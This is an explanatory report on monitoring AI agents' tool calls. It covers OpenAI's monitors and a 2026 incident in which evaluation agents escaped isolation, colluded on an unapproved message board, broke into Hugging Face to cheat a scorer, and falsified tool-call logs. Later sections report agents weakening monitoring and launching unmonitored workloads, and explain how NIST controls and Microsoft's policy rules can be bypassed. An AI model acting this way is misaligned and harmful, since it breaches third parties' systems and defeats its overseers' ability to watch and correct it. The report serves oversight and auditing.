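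Past failures are another possible reference set. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate monitor for an internal model that works unattended for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model had ignored an instruction to post its results only to the company's chat system and published them on a public code site. It had also shown other behavior that the pre-release tests missed. OpenAI suspended access and built a monitor that follows the session as it develops, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to review it.

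OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and the company judged all the misses to be low-severity. OpenAI concedes that the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour when a situation is replayed, so a replay without misbehaviour doesn't necessarily mean that a safeguard worked.

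OpenAI's grading of the misses is also open to question. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a shared machine, but the command happened to time out. In another, it tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines, and failed. OpenAI seems to have graded these partly by their effects. A miss rate measures how well the monitor recognises attempts, so it doesn't matter that the command timed out.

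### Why OpenAI relies on readable reasoning

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI treats the agent's reasoning as evidence, assuming that a model planning something it shouldn't do will usually write the plan down. This works only if models can't easily write one thing while planning another.

OpenAI had some experimental support for this in March. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that researchers at OpenAI and three universities built more than 14,000 test tasks in which a model has to follow an instruction about its chain of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3% of its chains of thought that were 10,000 characters long. One of its predecessors broke such a rule, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then broke the rule four more times. Across more than 13 models,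 success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1% for controlling reasoning and from 37.8% to 69.3% for controlling final answers. Telling a model that it was being monitored raised its success rate for reasoning by up to four percentage points.

These results suggest that GPT-5.4 Thinking would have difficulty deliberately disguising its reasoning. They are weaker evidence that its written reasoning is complete. A model that can't avoid a word when told to may still leave out a consideration it didn't need to write down, and the tests don't measure this. Because results vary between models, a company also has to repeat the tests for each new model it wants to monitor this way.

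### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off its production safety classifiers to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and was running the tests in an isolated environment, which the agents escaped.

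Much of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

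Many of the agents had tasks that no model had ever solved. They were trying to find a way to cheat the automated scorer, and they looked to Hugging Face's files for information on how it worked.

The Hugging Face incident was a harder test of OpenAI's monitoring than anything in the March figures, and the chain-of-thought monitor wasn't running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that its monitors covered many of its frontier training runs and "a significant majority" of internal coding use, but "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The 99.9% figure from March was a share of coding traffic, which didn't include these agents. If coding agents made 80% of a company's tool calls and evaluations made the rest, monitoring 99.9% of the coding agents' calls alone would cover only about 80% of the total.

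"A significant majority" is also a looser claim than 99.9%, and OpenAI doesn't explain the change. Staff may have started using new tools that the monitor didn't cover, or OpenAI may have worded the claim more cautiously after an incident.

OpenAI had a reason to switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests, since blocking would have spoiled the measurement. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that reads sessions and sends alerts, because it doesn't change the agent's score unless somebody stops the run. The better explanation is in the technical incident report OpenAI published the same day, which says its monitoring had historically focused more on internal coding than on research workloads.

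### Who noticed first

OpenAI's ordinary security monitoring in the research environment raised alerts before the break-in. The dates below come from OpenAI, except for Hugging Face's action on 13 July, which METR reports.

| Date in 2026 | What somebody noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response still don't grasp its significance in July |
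| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advise that the run can continue |
| 5 July | Monitoring raises an alert after agents have overloaded a shared service | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face acts against the intruder | It cuts off access to its systems |
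| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual account activity at OpenAI | OpenAI starts to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files | The two companies compare evidence and connect the incidents |

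OpenAI's staff were the first to notice that agents were misbehaving, but Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. An alert on 19 July started OpenAI's investigation, and OpenAI identified the source of the attack about a day later. This was four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

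Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to spot warning signs and to act on them. The failure to act seems more serious. On 27 June a detective control worked. A tool raised an alert, and responders found the right evaluation and the message board within it. Two weeks later, agents in the same type of evaluation broke into another company. A higher detection rate wouldn't have helped on 27 June, because the on-call staff already had the alert and had decided to let the run continue.

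During the delay on 19 July between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs, agents read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of passwords and keys. An auditor testing this control would therefore want to know both the time from harmful act to alert and the time from alert to shutdown.

### OpenAI's replay of the incident

In August OpenAI claimed that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in a later replay with the expanded system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

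The claim is plausible, partly because the agents wrote so openly about the activity that even a simple monitor could flag it. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" while deciding whether to continue. Another, which refused to take part, called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking".

But the replay tested a known case. For its review of past runs, OpenAI tuned its monitor with hindsight to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in this incident. If the deployed monitor contains the same improvements, the replay shows that OpenAI fixed this failure, but it is much weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle the next one. It's unclear which moment counts as the escape. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about three days before the breach, so the 30-hour figure probably starts from a later step. The replay also can't show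 how people would have responded to the alert.

No outsider has confirmed the result either. OpenAI and METR agreed on a scope that excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. METR says that any removal important to METR's conclusions is noted in the text.

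### What METR found in the transcripts

METR's investigators read about 1,300 transcripts with AI assistance. Their findings bear on whether a monitor should trust an agent's reasoning or its recorded actions. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts because they believed the scorer would check the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent falsified some tool-call records. All the cases METR found were small tests, though it can't rule out subtler cases. The agents showed no comparable interest in disguising their reasoning, and in the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than a human reader.

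This supports OpenAI's decision to read the reasoning, and it is a problem for any monitor that relies on tool calls alone. It also conflicts with OpenAI's statement in the technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Perhaps the monitors read a different copy of the log from the one the investigators received. Neither account settles this, and an auditor would have to, because a monitor's verdict depends on the accuracy of the log it reads.

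The agents' reasoning may not stay this candid. METR isn't sure why the agents didn't disguise it. It raises the possibility that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on the content of their reasoning, so the agents had learned to reason without regard to whether a scorer would read it. Agents that expected a monitor to read their reasoning might behave differently.

The investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigation also informally tested AI models as reviewers. The AI reviewers found 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls but missed several others that the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. The reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent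 description, and the AI reviewer's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. OpenAI's deployed monitors have different instructions and may do better, but GPT-5.6 Sol made these errors while doing much the same job, on sessions where the misconduct was often explicit.

METR had a good method for checking its coverage, which was to draw 100 random messages from the board and look for the action behind each one in the transcripts. From this it estimated that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. A company could run this check on its own agents wherever they leave traces in a second system, as with the payment ledger.

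### Wider coverage and harder reasoning

After the incident, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring every workload that connects a model to tools. As of August, it required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, which was then about to be released, the rule also covered all other uses with tools. By October, according to Business Today, the company was monitoring all its frontier training runs and evaluations, and the internal use of its coding agent Codex.

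OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging a problem, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the default was the opposite, and the run continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. According to Business Today, when a model in training reached the internet without permission in September, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is only one case, but it is better evidence than a replay because it happened live.

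The monitoring still has gaps. The August rule exempts weaker models, and OpenAI has also found monitored agents that launched further workloads without monitoring, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*. A coverage figure based on sessions started by people would leave out these workloads. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that in October two agents weakened parts of the monitoring during routine coding tasks.

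The evidence for readable reasoning also predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September. At the launch, OpenAI conceded that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to SMARTmania. The 0.3% figure from March is for an older model, and the replay used transcripts from agents that were less capable and, it seems, easier to read.

More coverage may not make up for a higher miss rate. The share of harmful sessions that a monitor catches is its coverage multiplied by one minus its miss rate, provided that harm is equally common in monitored and unmonitored sessions. A monitor that covers 80% of sessions and misses 10% of the harmful ones catches 72% of them. If coverage rises to 100% but a less readable model raises the miss rate to 30%, the monitor catches 70%. OpenAI has published a good deal about coverage, but nobody can measure the miss rate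 without a reference set.

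## NIST's risk framework and security controls

NIST publishes two documents that a company can use to describe and check a monitor of tool calls. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released in January 2023, is a voluntary list of outcomes for managing the risks of AI systems. SP 800-53 is a much longer catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies must use and other organisations can adopt. NIST wrote neither for AI agents, and most of its guidance on agents is still in preparation.

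### The four functions of the AI RMF

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the refund agent, the company would start under govern by naming who answers for the agent and who may switch it off. Under map, it would write down what the agent is for, which tools it has and what could go wrong, such as a refund before the goods are back. Under measure, it would test how often that happens and how often the monitor stops it. Under manage, it would decide whether to reduce each risk, accept it, pass it to an insurer, or avoid it by taking the refund tool away. NIST expects organisations to repeat the cycle for as long as the system is in use.

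The functions break down into 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome in a sentence or two, and none sets a numerical threshold. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each outcome, and NIST tells organisations to use as many or as few as suit them. A company that claims to "follow the AI RMF" therefore tells customers very little unless it lists the outcomes it worked on and the evidence for each. The same is true of a vendor that maps its product to the framework, as Microsoft does with its Agent Governance Toolkit.

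NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. At the end of August 2026, NIST still described the update as under way, with the Playbook to follow. The outcomes that matter most for a tool-use monitor don't mention any of those subjects, but NIST may change or renumber other parts too. Since NIST gives each revision a new version number, a company that cites an outcome should write "AI RMF 1.0" next to it.

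### Six outcomes that apply to a tool-use monitor

**MEASURE 2.4**, the outcome companies are most likely to cite, calls for monitoring the behaviour of an AI system and its components in production. A tool-call monitor is one way to do this, but it is also a component of the system, so the company should monitor it too. However, the outcome covers only components "as identified in the map function", so a company that forgot to list the monitor when it mapped the system could meet the outcome without ever checking the monitor.

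The *Measure* chapter of NIST's Playbook suggests comparing figures from production with those from testing, and using control limits to spot anomalies. Suppose the refund monitor flagged 1.2% of calls in testing and now receives 10,000 a week. It should flag about 120, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.012 × 0.988), or about 11. Control limits three standard deviations either side are roughly 87 and 153. If the agent starts making a fifth of its calls through the command line, bypassing the monitor, the monitor receives only 8,000 and flags about 96. An alert based only on the number of flags would then fail to trigger in about four weeks out of five, because the count would still be within the limits. Comparing the log with the payment ledger would reveal the missing calls much sooner.

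**MEASURE 2.7** covers evaluating and documenting security and resilience. In the Playbook, NIST suggests red-team exercises, in which testers attack the system, and recommends recording the range of conditions they tried. For Anthropic's result of no successes in 720 attempts, that record would include the 72 scenarios and the use of attacks prepared against an older model. NIST also suggests tracking "time-to-bypass", the time an attacker needs to get past a defence. This is useful alongside the miss rate because attackers can try again. If a monitor misses 10% of harmful calls and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of getting at least one through.

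Under **MEASURE 2.13**, the organisation evaluates whether its methods of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) are effective, and documents the result. NIST warns in the Playbook that people can oversimplify or game metrics, but it mostly suggests reviewing them regularly. A company could run a more specific check by breaking the monitor on purpose. Suppose 4 of 40 planted refunds get past the monitor, a miss rate of 10%. The company then switches off the rule on return status in a test copy and submits the same 40 requests. If 4 still get through, the test set contains no refund that only this rule would have stopped, so the 10% miss rate doesn't measure how well the rule works.

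**MEASURE 1.1** has the organisation document the risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured". The Playbook adds that it should justify each omission. Of NIST's outcomes, this one best fits a missing miss rate. OpenAI, for example, could have recorded here that it had no miss rate for harmful sessions that employees didn't notice. It helps to record separately what the organisation will not measure and what it cannot, because a larger budget can fix the first. But the outcome covers only risks that the organisation listed under the MAP function. If nobody thought of refunds split across several accounts, the company would not have to measure that risk or explain why it hadn't.

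**MANAGE 1.4** deals with residual risk, which NIST defines here as "the sum of all unmitigated risks" to end users and to those who acquire the system. This definition is awkward for a monitor. A refund company with five harmful calls a week and a monitor that misses 10% of them will let through about 26 a year. Read literally, the definition might not count those 26, because the company has mitigated the risk by installing the monitor. NIST's glossary defines residual risk as the risk that remains after security measures, which clearly includes them and is the better definition to use. *Manage*, the corresponding chapter of NIST's Playbook, suggests recording which risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or barely mitigated, and telling those downstream about known limitations and the conditions for safe operation. Anthropic's warning that auto mode should not replace careful review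 of high-stakes infrastructure is a notice of this kind.

**MANAGE 4.1** calls for organisations to implement plans for monitoring after deployment, not only write them. The plans include ways for users to give feedback, appeal a decision and override it, as well as incident response, recovery, decommissioning and change management. For the refund agent, this means that a customer whose legitimate refund was blocked can reach a person, somebody has the authority to stop the agent when an alert comes in, and the company tests the monitor again after replacing the agent's model. On 27 June, OpenAI's tool raised an alert but the run continued, which shows why the plan should cover the response to alerts.

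NIST comes closest to asking for error rates in its suggestions for another outcome, MEASURE 2.3. It suggests documenting false positive and false negative rates against ground truth in the setting where the system is used, along with any differences between that setting and the test setting. These are the right measures for a monitor, but they are only suggestions, and NIST wrote them for AI systems in general. A company could therefore report the error rates of its agent and omit those of the classifier that monitors it.

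### Logging and monitoring in SP 800-53

SP 800-53 is more specific about what an organisation has to do. Each control has a code and a statement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it reviews a log. Many controls have optional enhancements. NIST has selected controls and enhancements for three baselines, which apply to systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

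The audit and accountability (AU) family covers logging. AU-2 requires the organisation to choose which types of event to log and explain why these are enough to investigate an incident. AU-3 specifies what each record must contain, and AU-12 requires the system to generate the records. AU-9 protects logs from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, which matters more when the agent being logged can run shell commands. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified records of their tool calls, and the deleted `audit_log` table in the Aegis example is a simpler form of the same problem.

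A runtime monitor would most naturally fall under SI-4, a control in the system and information integrity (SI) family. SI-4 requires the organisation to monitor its system for attacks, signs of possible attacks and unauthorised connections, and to identify unauthorised use by methods it chooses. The organisation also defines the monitoring objectives, so the refund company could write "detect refunds above 200" as its objective and satisfy the control with a monitor that catches one threat in ten.

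A harder problem in applying SI-4 to agents is that security monitoring traditionally looks for intruders, or for insiders who exceed their permissions, while an overeager agent uses its own valid credentials to call a function it has permission to call. The engineer's agent that deleted shared branches would have looked like any authorised user to such a monitor. A company can fix this by defining "unauthorised use" to include actions the user did not ask for, but then it needs a monitor that can determine what the user asked for, which is where Anthropic's classifier made most of its mistakes.

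Enhancement SI-4(9) requires an organisation to test its intrusion-monitoring tools at a set interval. It is the closest the catalogue comes to requiring organisations to measure the miss rate, but NIST leaves it out of all three baselines. An organisation can therefore meet every SI-4 requirement in the high baseline without running this test.

CA-7, continuous monitoring, is about checking that an organisation's controls still work, including SI-4, which covers watching the system for trouble. The organisation chooses metrics, decides how often to collect them and how often to reassess its controls, then acts on the results and reports them. For the refund monitor, sensible metrics would be the share of payments in the ledger with a matching entry in the monitor's log, the share of planted harmful refunds that get through, and the number of calls that passed because the monitor timed out.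 NIST leaves the choice of metrics to the organisation, so a company could instead choose the monitor's uptime, which could be high even if the monitor allowed every call.

CA-5 covers weaknesses that the organisation knows about. It keeps a plan of action and milestones, usually shortened to POA&M, that lists what it will do to correct them, and updates the plan after assessments, audits and continuous monitoring. An entry for the refund agent might look like this:

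- **Weakness:** the agent can reach the payment service from the command line, so about a fifth of its calls bypass the monitor.
- **Action:** remove the payment credential from the agent's environment.
- **Owner and date:** head of platform engineering, 30 November.
- **Until then:** compare the ledger with the monitor's log every night.

This format works well for weaknesses that someone can fix, but less well for a limitation with no known fix. Anthropic's engineers tried to stop the classifier from mistaking vague requests for consent and found no change worth making, so they could not have entered a realistic completion date. Such a limitation belongs in the record of residual risk, with the name of the person who accepted it. Otherwise the company may keep postponing the same milestone, and readers of the plan will assume that a fix is coming.

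### Examining, interviewing and testing

SP 800-53A is the companion guide for assessing the controls. It breaks each control into short statements that an assessor finds "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". To decide, the assessor can examine documents, settings and records, interview the people responsible, or test the mechanism by running it and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

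AU-3, for example, lists six things that every record must establish. An assessor could apply it to the refund monitor's log.

| Required content | What the refund log contains | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | The function's name, `issue_refund` | Satisfied |
| Time | When the monitor received the call | Satisfied |
| Place | The server on which the agent ran | Satisfied |
| Source | The session that produced the call | Satisfied |
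| Outcome | "Allowed" or "blocked" | Other than satisfied |
| Identities involved | The customer and the order, but not the receiving bank account | Other than satisfied |

The assessor first examines the logging procedure and a sample of entries. According to the procedure, the `result` field holds the outcome of the refund, and every sampled entry has a value in that field. In the interview, the engineer says that "allowed" means the money went out. The assessor then tests a refund to a closed bank account in an isolated copy of the system. The monitor allows the call and the payment service rejects it, but the log still reads "allowed". The test shows that the field records the monitor's decision rather than the outcome of the refund, which neither the documents nor the interview had revealed.

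The missing bank account is easier to find, since anyone who examines an entry can see that it isn't there. An investigator would need the account to notice that eleven refunds went to the same one.

A log can also satisfy all of AU-3 and still omit a fifth of the calls, because AU-3 covers only the content of records that exist. Generating the records falls under AU-12, and the organisation specifies which parts of the system that control covers.

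The three methods resemble the PCAOB's inquiry, inspection and re-performance. The PCAOB says that inquiry alone is never enough, but SP 800-53A lets the assessor and the organisation decide which methods to use for each control and how thoroughly to apply them. A customer who reads that AU-3 was "satisfied" should therefore ask whether anyone ran a test. In the guide, "coverage" means the number and range of things the assessor looked at, not the share of calls or threats that a monitor covers.

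### What practitioners told NIST about monitoring

Agents make these documents harder to apply, and NIST has asked practitioners where they get stuck. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, summarised three workshops from 2025 and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts took part, together with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, sorts monitoring into six categories:

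- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operations, or whether its infrastructure provides consistent service;
- human factors, such as the quality of its output and how people use it;
- security against attack and misuse;
- compliance with laws, standards and policies;
- large-scale impacts on people.

A tool-call monitor fits mainly under security, but catching an agent's unintentional mistakes is closer to functionality. A company that assigns the monitor to its security team alone may leave nobody responsible for catching those mistakes.

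Rao and colleagues distinguish gaps, which are areas that need more attention, from barriers, which are known obstacles. For security they list one barrier, the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour, and no gaps. A model may behave well when it believes it is being watched and pursue other aims when it thinks detection is unlikely. NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced the findings, calls the same problem a gap and describes methods for detecting deception as "underexplored". The page's wording seems to describe the field more accurately, given how new the experiments on controlling chains of thought are.

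Rao and colleagues put most of the difficulties of security monitoring, including the reporting of incidents and vulnerabilities, in a separate list of challenges common to all six categories, so the short list for security doesn't mean that the problem is nearly solved. Security also took up a smaller share of the workshop comments than of the papers, so participants may have talked about other things.

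For compliance, the report identifies one gap, that many organisations hardly track violations of their terms of service, and one barrier, the complexity of policies that change over time and differ between countries. Most of the compliance problems concerned what to monitor, and few concerned how to monitor it. One participant asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. The report does not answer this, and NIST lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question.

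Several of the common challenges also arose at Anthropic and OpenAI. Participants complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", which is one reason the two companies' figures are so hard to compare. They also lacked reliable reference data, as OpenAI does for its miss rate. One said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Others didn't know what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly, or which systems staff were using on personal accounts. Another barrier was that logs were scattered across different parts of a system, which makes traffic coverage difficult to calculate because nobody has a complete count of the calls.

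These findings record opinions, and Rao and colleagues didn't test any monitors. The number of comments on a subject shows how much people discussed it, which may have little to do with how serious it is. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, almost a year before Anthropic released auto mode. But the participants' main request, for guidance on how to monitor, is still reasonable because NIST has published little such guidance for agents.

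### Overlays and drafts for AI systems

NIST plans to adapt SP 800-53 mainly through a series of control overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a ready-made selection of controls and enhancements for a particular kind of system, with extra guidance. An overlay for agents could set the monitoring objectives that companies now define for themselves and add SI-4(9) to the standard set.

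NIST has not yet published an overlay for AI agents, even as a public draft. Its August 2025 concept paper planned five use cases, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists only one further text, an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS because an executive order of 29 September requires federal departments to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

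NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, a voluntary document that adds AI priorities to its general Cybersecurity Framework (CSF 2.0). Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and defending against attackers who use AI. Tool-call monitoring falls mostly in the first. The preliminary draft was open for comment until 30 January 2026. According to Crowell's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the profile doesn't replace existing frameworks, but regulators and plaintiffs could come to use it as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care.

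MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST wants to examine how logging and monitoring should change for AI, which may lead to an update of SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs. NIST also plans a group on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents.

The most directly relevant text so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for the small group of organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The fourth practice is to validate and secure the monitors themselves. Making this a separate practice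 goes beyond the SP 800-53 baselines.

The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies or safeguards, without instruction from the operator or an attacker. This covers the overeager agents that SI-4 handles badly. It excludes a refund that an agent pays because of a prompt injection, since an attacker directed the payment. The company would lose the same amount if the agent had paid the refund without instruction, but the remedy would differ. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs a record of what the agent had read before it made the tool call.

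## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

In April 2026 Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of programs for controlling AI agents. A company connects the toolkit to its agent and writes a policy file. Before each tool call runs, the toolkit checks it against that file, mainly using fixed rules.

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes the toolkit as the first to address all ten risks on the security organisation OWASP's December 2025 list of threats to agents. Microsoft has also graded the toolkit against that list and against NIST's AI RMF. The grades cover many components, including agent identity checks and emergency shutdown, but the policy engine is the part that decides on tool calls.

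### A refund rule, step by step

Policy files use YAML, a plain-text format for settings. One for the refund agent might contain this:

```yaml
rules:
  - name: refund-cap
    condition: {field: amount, operator: gt, value: 200}
    action: deny
    priority: 100
    message: "A supervisor must approve refunds above 200"
  - name: goods-not-back
    condition: {field: return_status, operator: ne, value: received}
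    action: deny
    priority: 90
    message: "Confirm the return first"
defaults:
  action: allow
```

Here `gt` means "greater than" and `ne` means "not equal to". In Microsoft's draft specification, *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), each rule tests one field against one value. When the agent proposes a call, the engine receives facts about the call, tries the rules in order of priority and stops at the first match. A rule can allow the call, deny it, or allow it and mark it for review. If no rule matches, the engine applies the default action, which is "allow" unless the policy's author changes it.

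For order 4821, the amount is 127 and the return status is "not_shipped". The first rule doesn't match but the second does, so the engine denies the refund and returns the message. A refund of 201 would fail at the first rule whatever the customer's email said, because that rule reads only the amount. A tester can check the cap with a few calls using amounts on either side of 200. The PCAOB's benchmarking shortcut would suit this rule as long as nobody changes the file, the engine or the software that supplies the amount.

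The engine keeps no memory between calls, so the company's own software has to look up the return status and pass it along. If the warehouse system is down and the status is missing, the second rule doesn't match and the refund goes out. This is because the specification treats any condition on a missing field as false, even one that tests for "not equal". Most people who read the rule would expect the opposite. A refund call with no amount gets past the cap for the same reason, and a payment service might treat it as a full refund.

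The company could change the default to "deny" and add a rule that allows refunds when the status is "received". This would block a refund with no status, but a received item with no amount would still be refunded, because the new rule checks only the status and no earlier rule can match a missing amount. Reordering the rules doesn't help. The company would have to run two checks in series, both of which must allow the call, or write the rule in Rego or Cedar, policy languages that can combine conditions and that the toolkit also supports.

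The draft also has conflicting rules for what happens when Rego or Cedar fails. One passage requires the engine to deny the call after any error, including an error in communicating with an outside policy program. Another tells the engine to skip any program that reports an error and to use the default if they all do. If the default is left at "allow", the refund goes through under the second passage.

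Companies can also keep a general policy at the top of a folder tree and more specific ones below it. The specification forbids a lower file from replacing a general "deny" rule of the same name. But a lower file can add an "allow" rule with a new name and a higher priority, and since the first match wins, that rule seems to defeat the general one anyway. (There is a setting under which any denial wins, but it isn't the default.)

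### What the rules cannot judge

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* is franker about the product's limits than most vendors' documentation. The toolkit checks an agent's actions, not the reasoning behind them. If the policy lets an agent read the customer database and post to the chat service Slack, the agent can post the customer list in a public channel, because each call is allowed on its own. The toolkit also doesn't detect planted instructions that have corrupted the agent's reasoning, or check whether the text in an allowed call is true. The refund rules can catch eleven refunds to one bank account only if the company's software counts them and passes the count to the engine.

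The audit log records each action the agent attempted and the engine's decision on it. As with the refund log the assessor tested, an "allowed" entry doesn't mean the money went out.

Rules that search for text can block harmless calls and miss harmful ones. The toolkit can block calls whose arguments contain a given word, in upper or lower case. A rule against "delete" would stop a legitimate refund with the note "please delete my old address", and an attacker could avoid it by writing "remove". In the Microsoft blog post *Agent Governance Toolkit*, mosiddi (2026) explains that the engine therefore has a second layer, a classifier that tries to recognise dangerous goals however they are phrased. The post warns that no built-in rule set is exhaustive and that companies must review the sample rules before using them. It gives no miss rate for the classifier.

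If a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load a policy file, the engine allows everything, while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". Of the toolkit's limitations, this one would worry an auditor most. Microsoft credits an outside red team with finding the problem and recommends a strict mode that denies anything the policy doesn't expressly permit.

### Microsoft's grades against the NIST framework

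Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026) is labelled an internal self-assessment and uses three grades. "Fully addressed" means production-ready code with tests and documentation meets the requirement. "Partially addressed" means the core capability exists but has documented gaps or limitations. "Gap" means no code or documentation addresses the requirement.

The assessment accepts source files, documents, speed benchmarks and policy templates as evidence, which can show that a feature exists but not how often it fails. It mentions a set of attack examples and a benchmark of 30 scenarios but gives no results for either. The toolkit also needs very little evidence to avoid a grade of "gap". For GOVERN 3, which covers the diversity and expertise of the workforce, the toolkit's contribution guide and code of conduct were enough for a partial grade, even though they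 apply to the toolkit's developers and not to the company using it.

Microsoft says the toolkit fully addresses 12 of 19 subcategories (63%) and partially addresses the other 7, but the individual grades add up to 13 full and 6 partial. The difference probably comes from MEASURE 3, on tracking risks over time, which has a full grade even though the toolkit loses its record of an agent's normal behaviour when the session ends. Under Microsoft's definition, that limitation makes the grade partial, and correcting it would give the stated totals of 12 and 7.

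The 19 items, which run from GOVERN 1 to MANAGE 4, are what NIST calls categories rather than subcategories. The 72 subcategories are one level down. A single partial grade for MEASURE 2 therefore covers 13 outcomes, including monitoring in production (2.4), security testing (2.7) and checking whether the tests are effective (2.13). The 12 fully addressed categories contain 40 of the 72 subcategories, so even if the toolkit met all 40, its score would be 56%.

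The toolkit almost certainly doesn't meet every subcategory in the categories where Microsoft gives it full grades. Microsoft supports the full grade for MANAGE 1 with 13 components, such as rate limiters, a kill switch and circuit breakers, which halt calls after repeated failures. None of them documents residual risk, the subject of MANAGE 1.4. Microsoft bases the full grade for MEASURE 1 on performance targets and trust scores, and cites nothing about the risks that an organisation can't measure (MEASURE 1.1). The page of known limitations would have been good evidence for both subcategories, but Microsoft doesn't cite it.

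Microsoft gave full marks on three NIST requirements, but in each case it seems to have graded a different requirement from the one NIST wrote. GOVERN 4 concerns a culture in which teams consider and communicate risk, but Microsoft graded it on digitally signed plug-ins and other supply-chain controls, which belong under GOVERN 6. GOVERN 5 concerns engagement with people outside the development team, but Microsoft graded it on software that sorts agents by risk level. For GOVERN 6 itself, Microsoft cited its published mappings to seven other frameworks as evidence.

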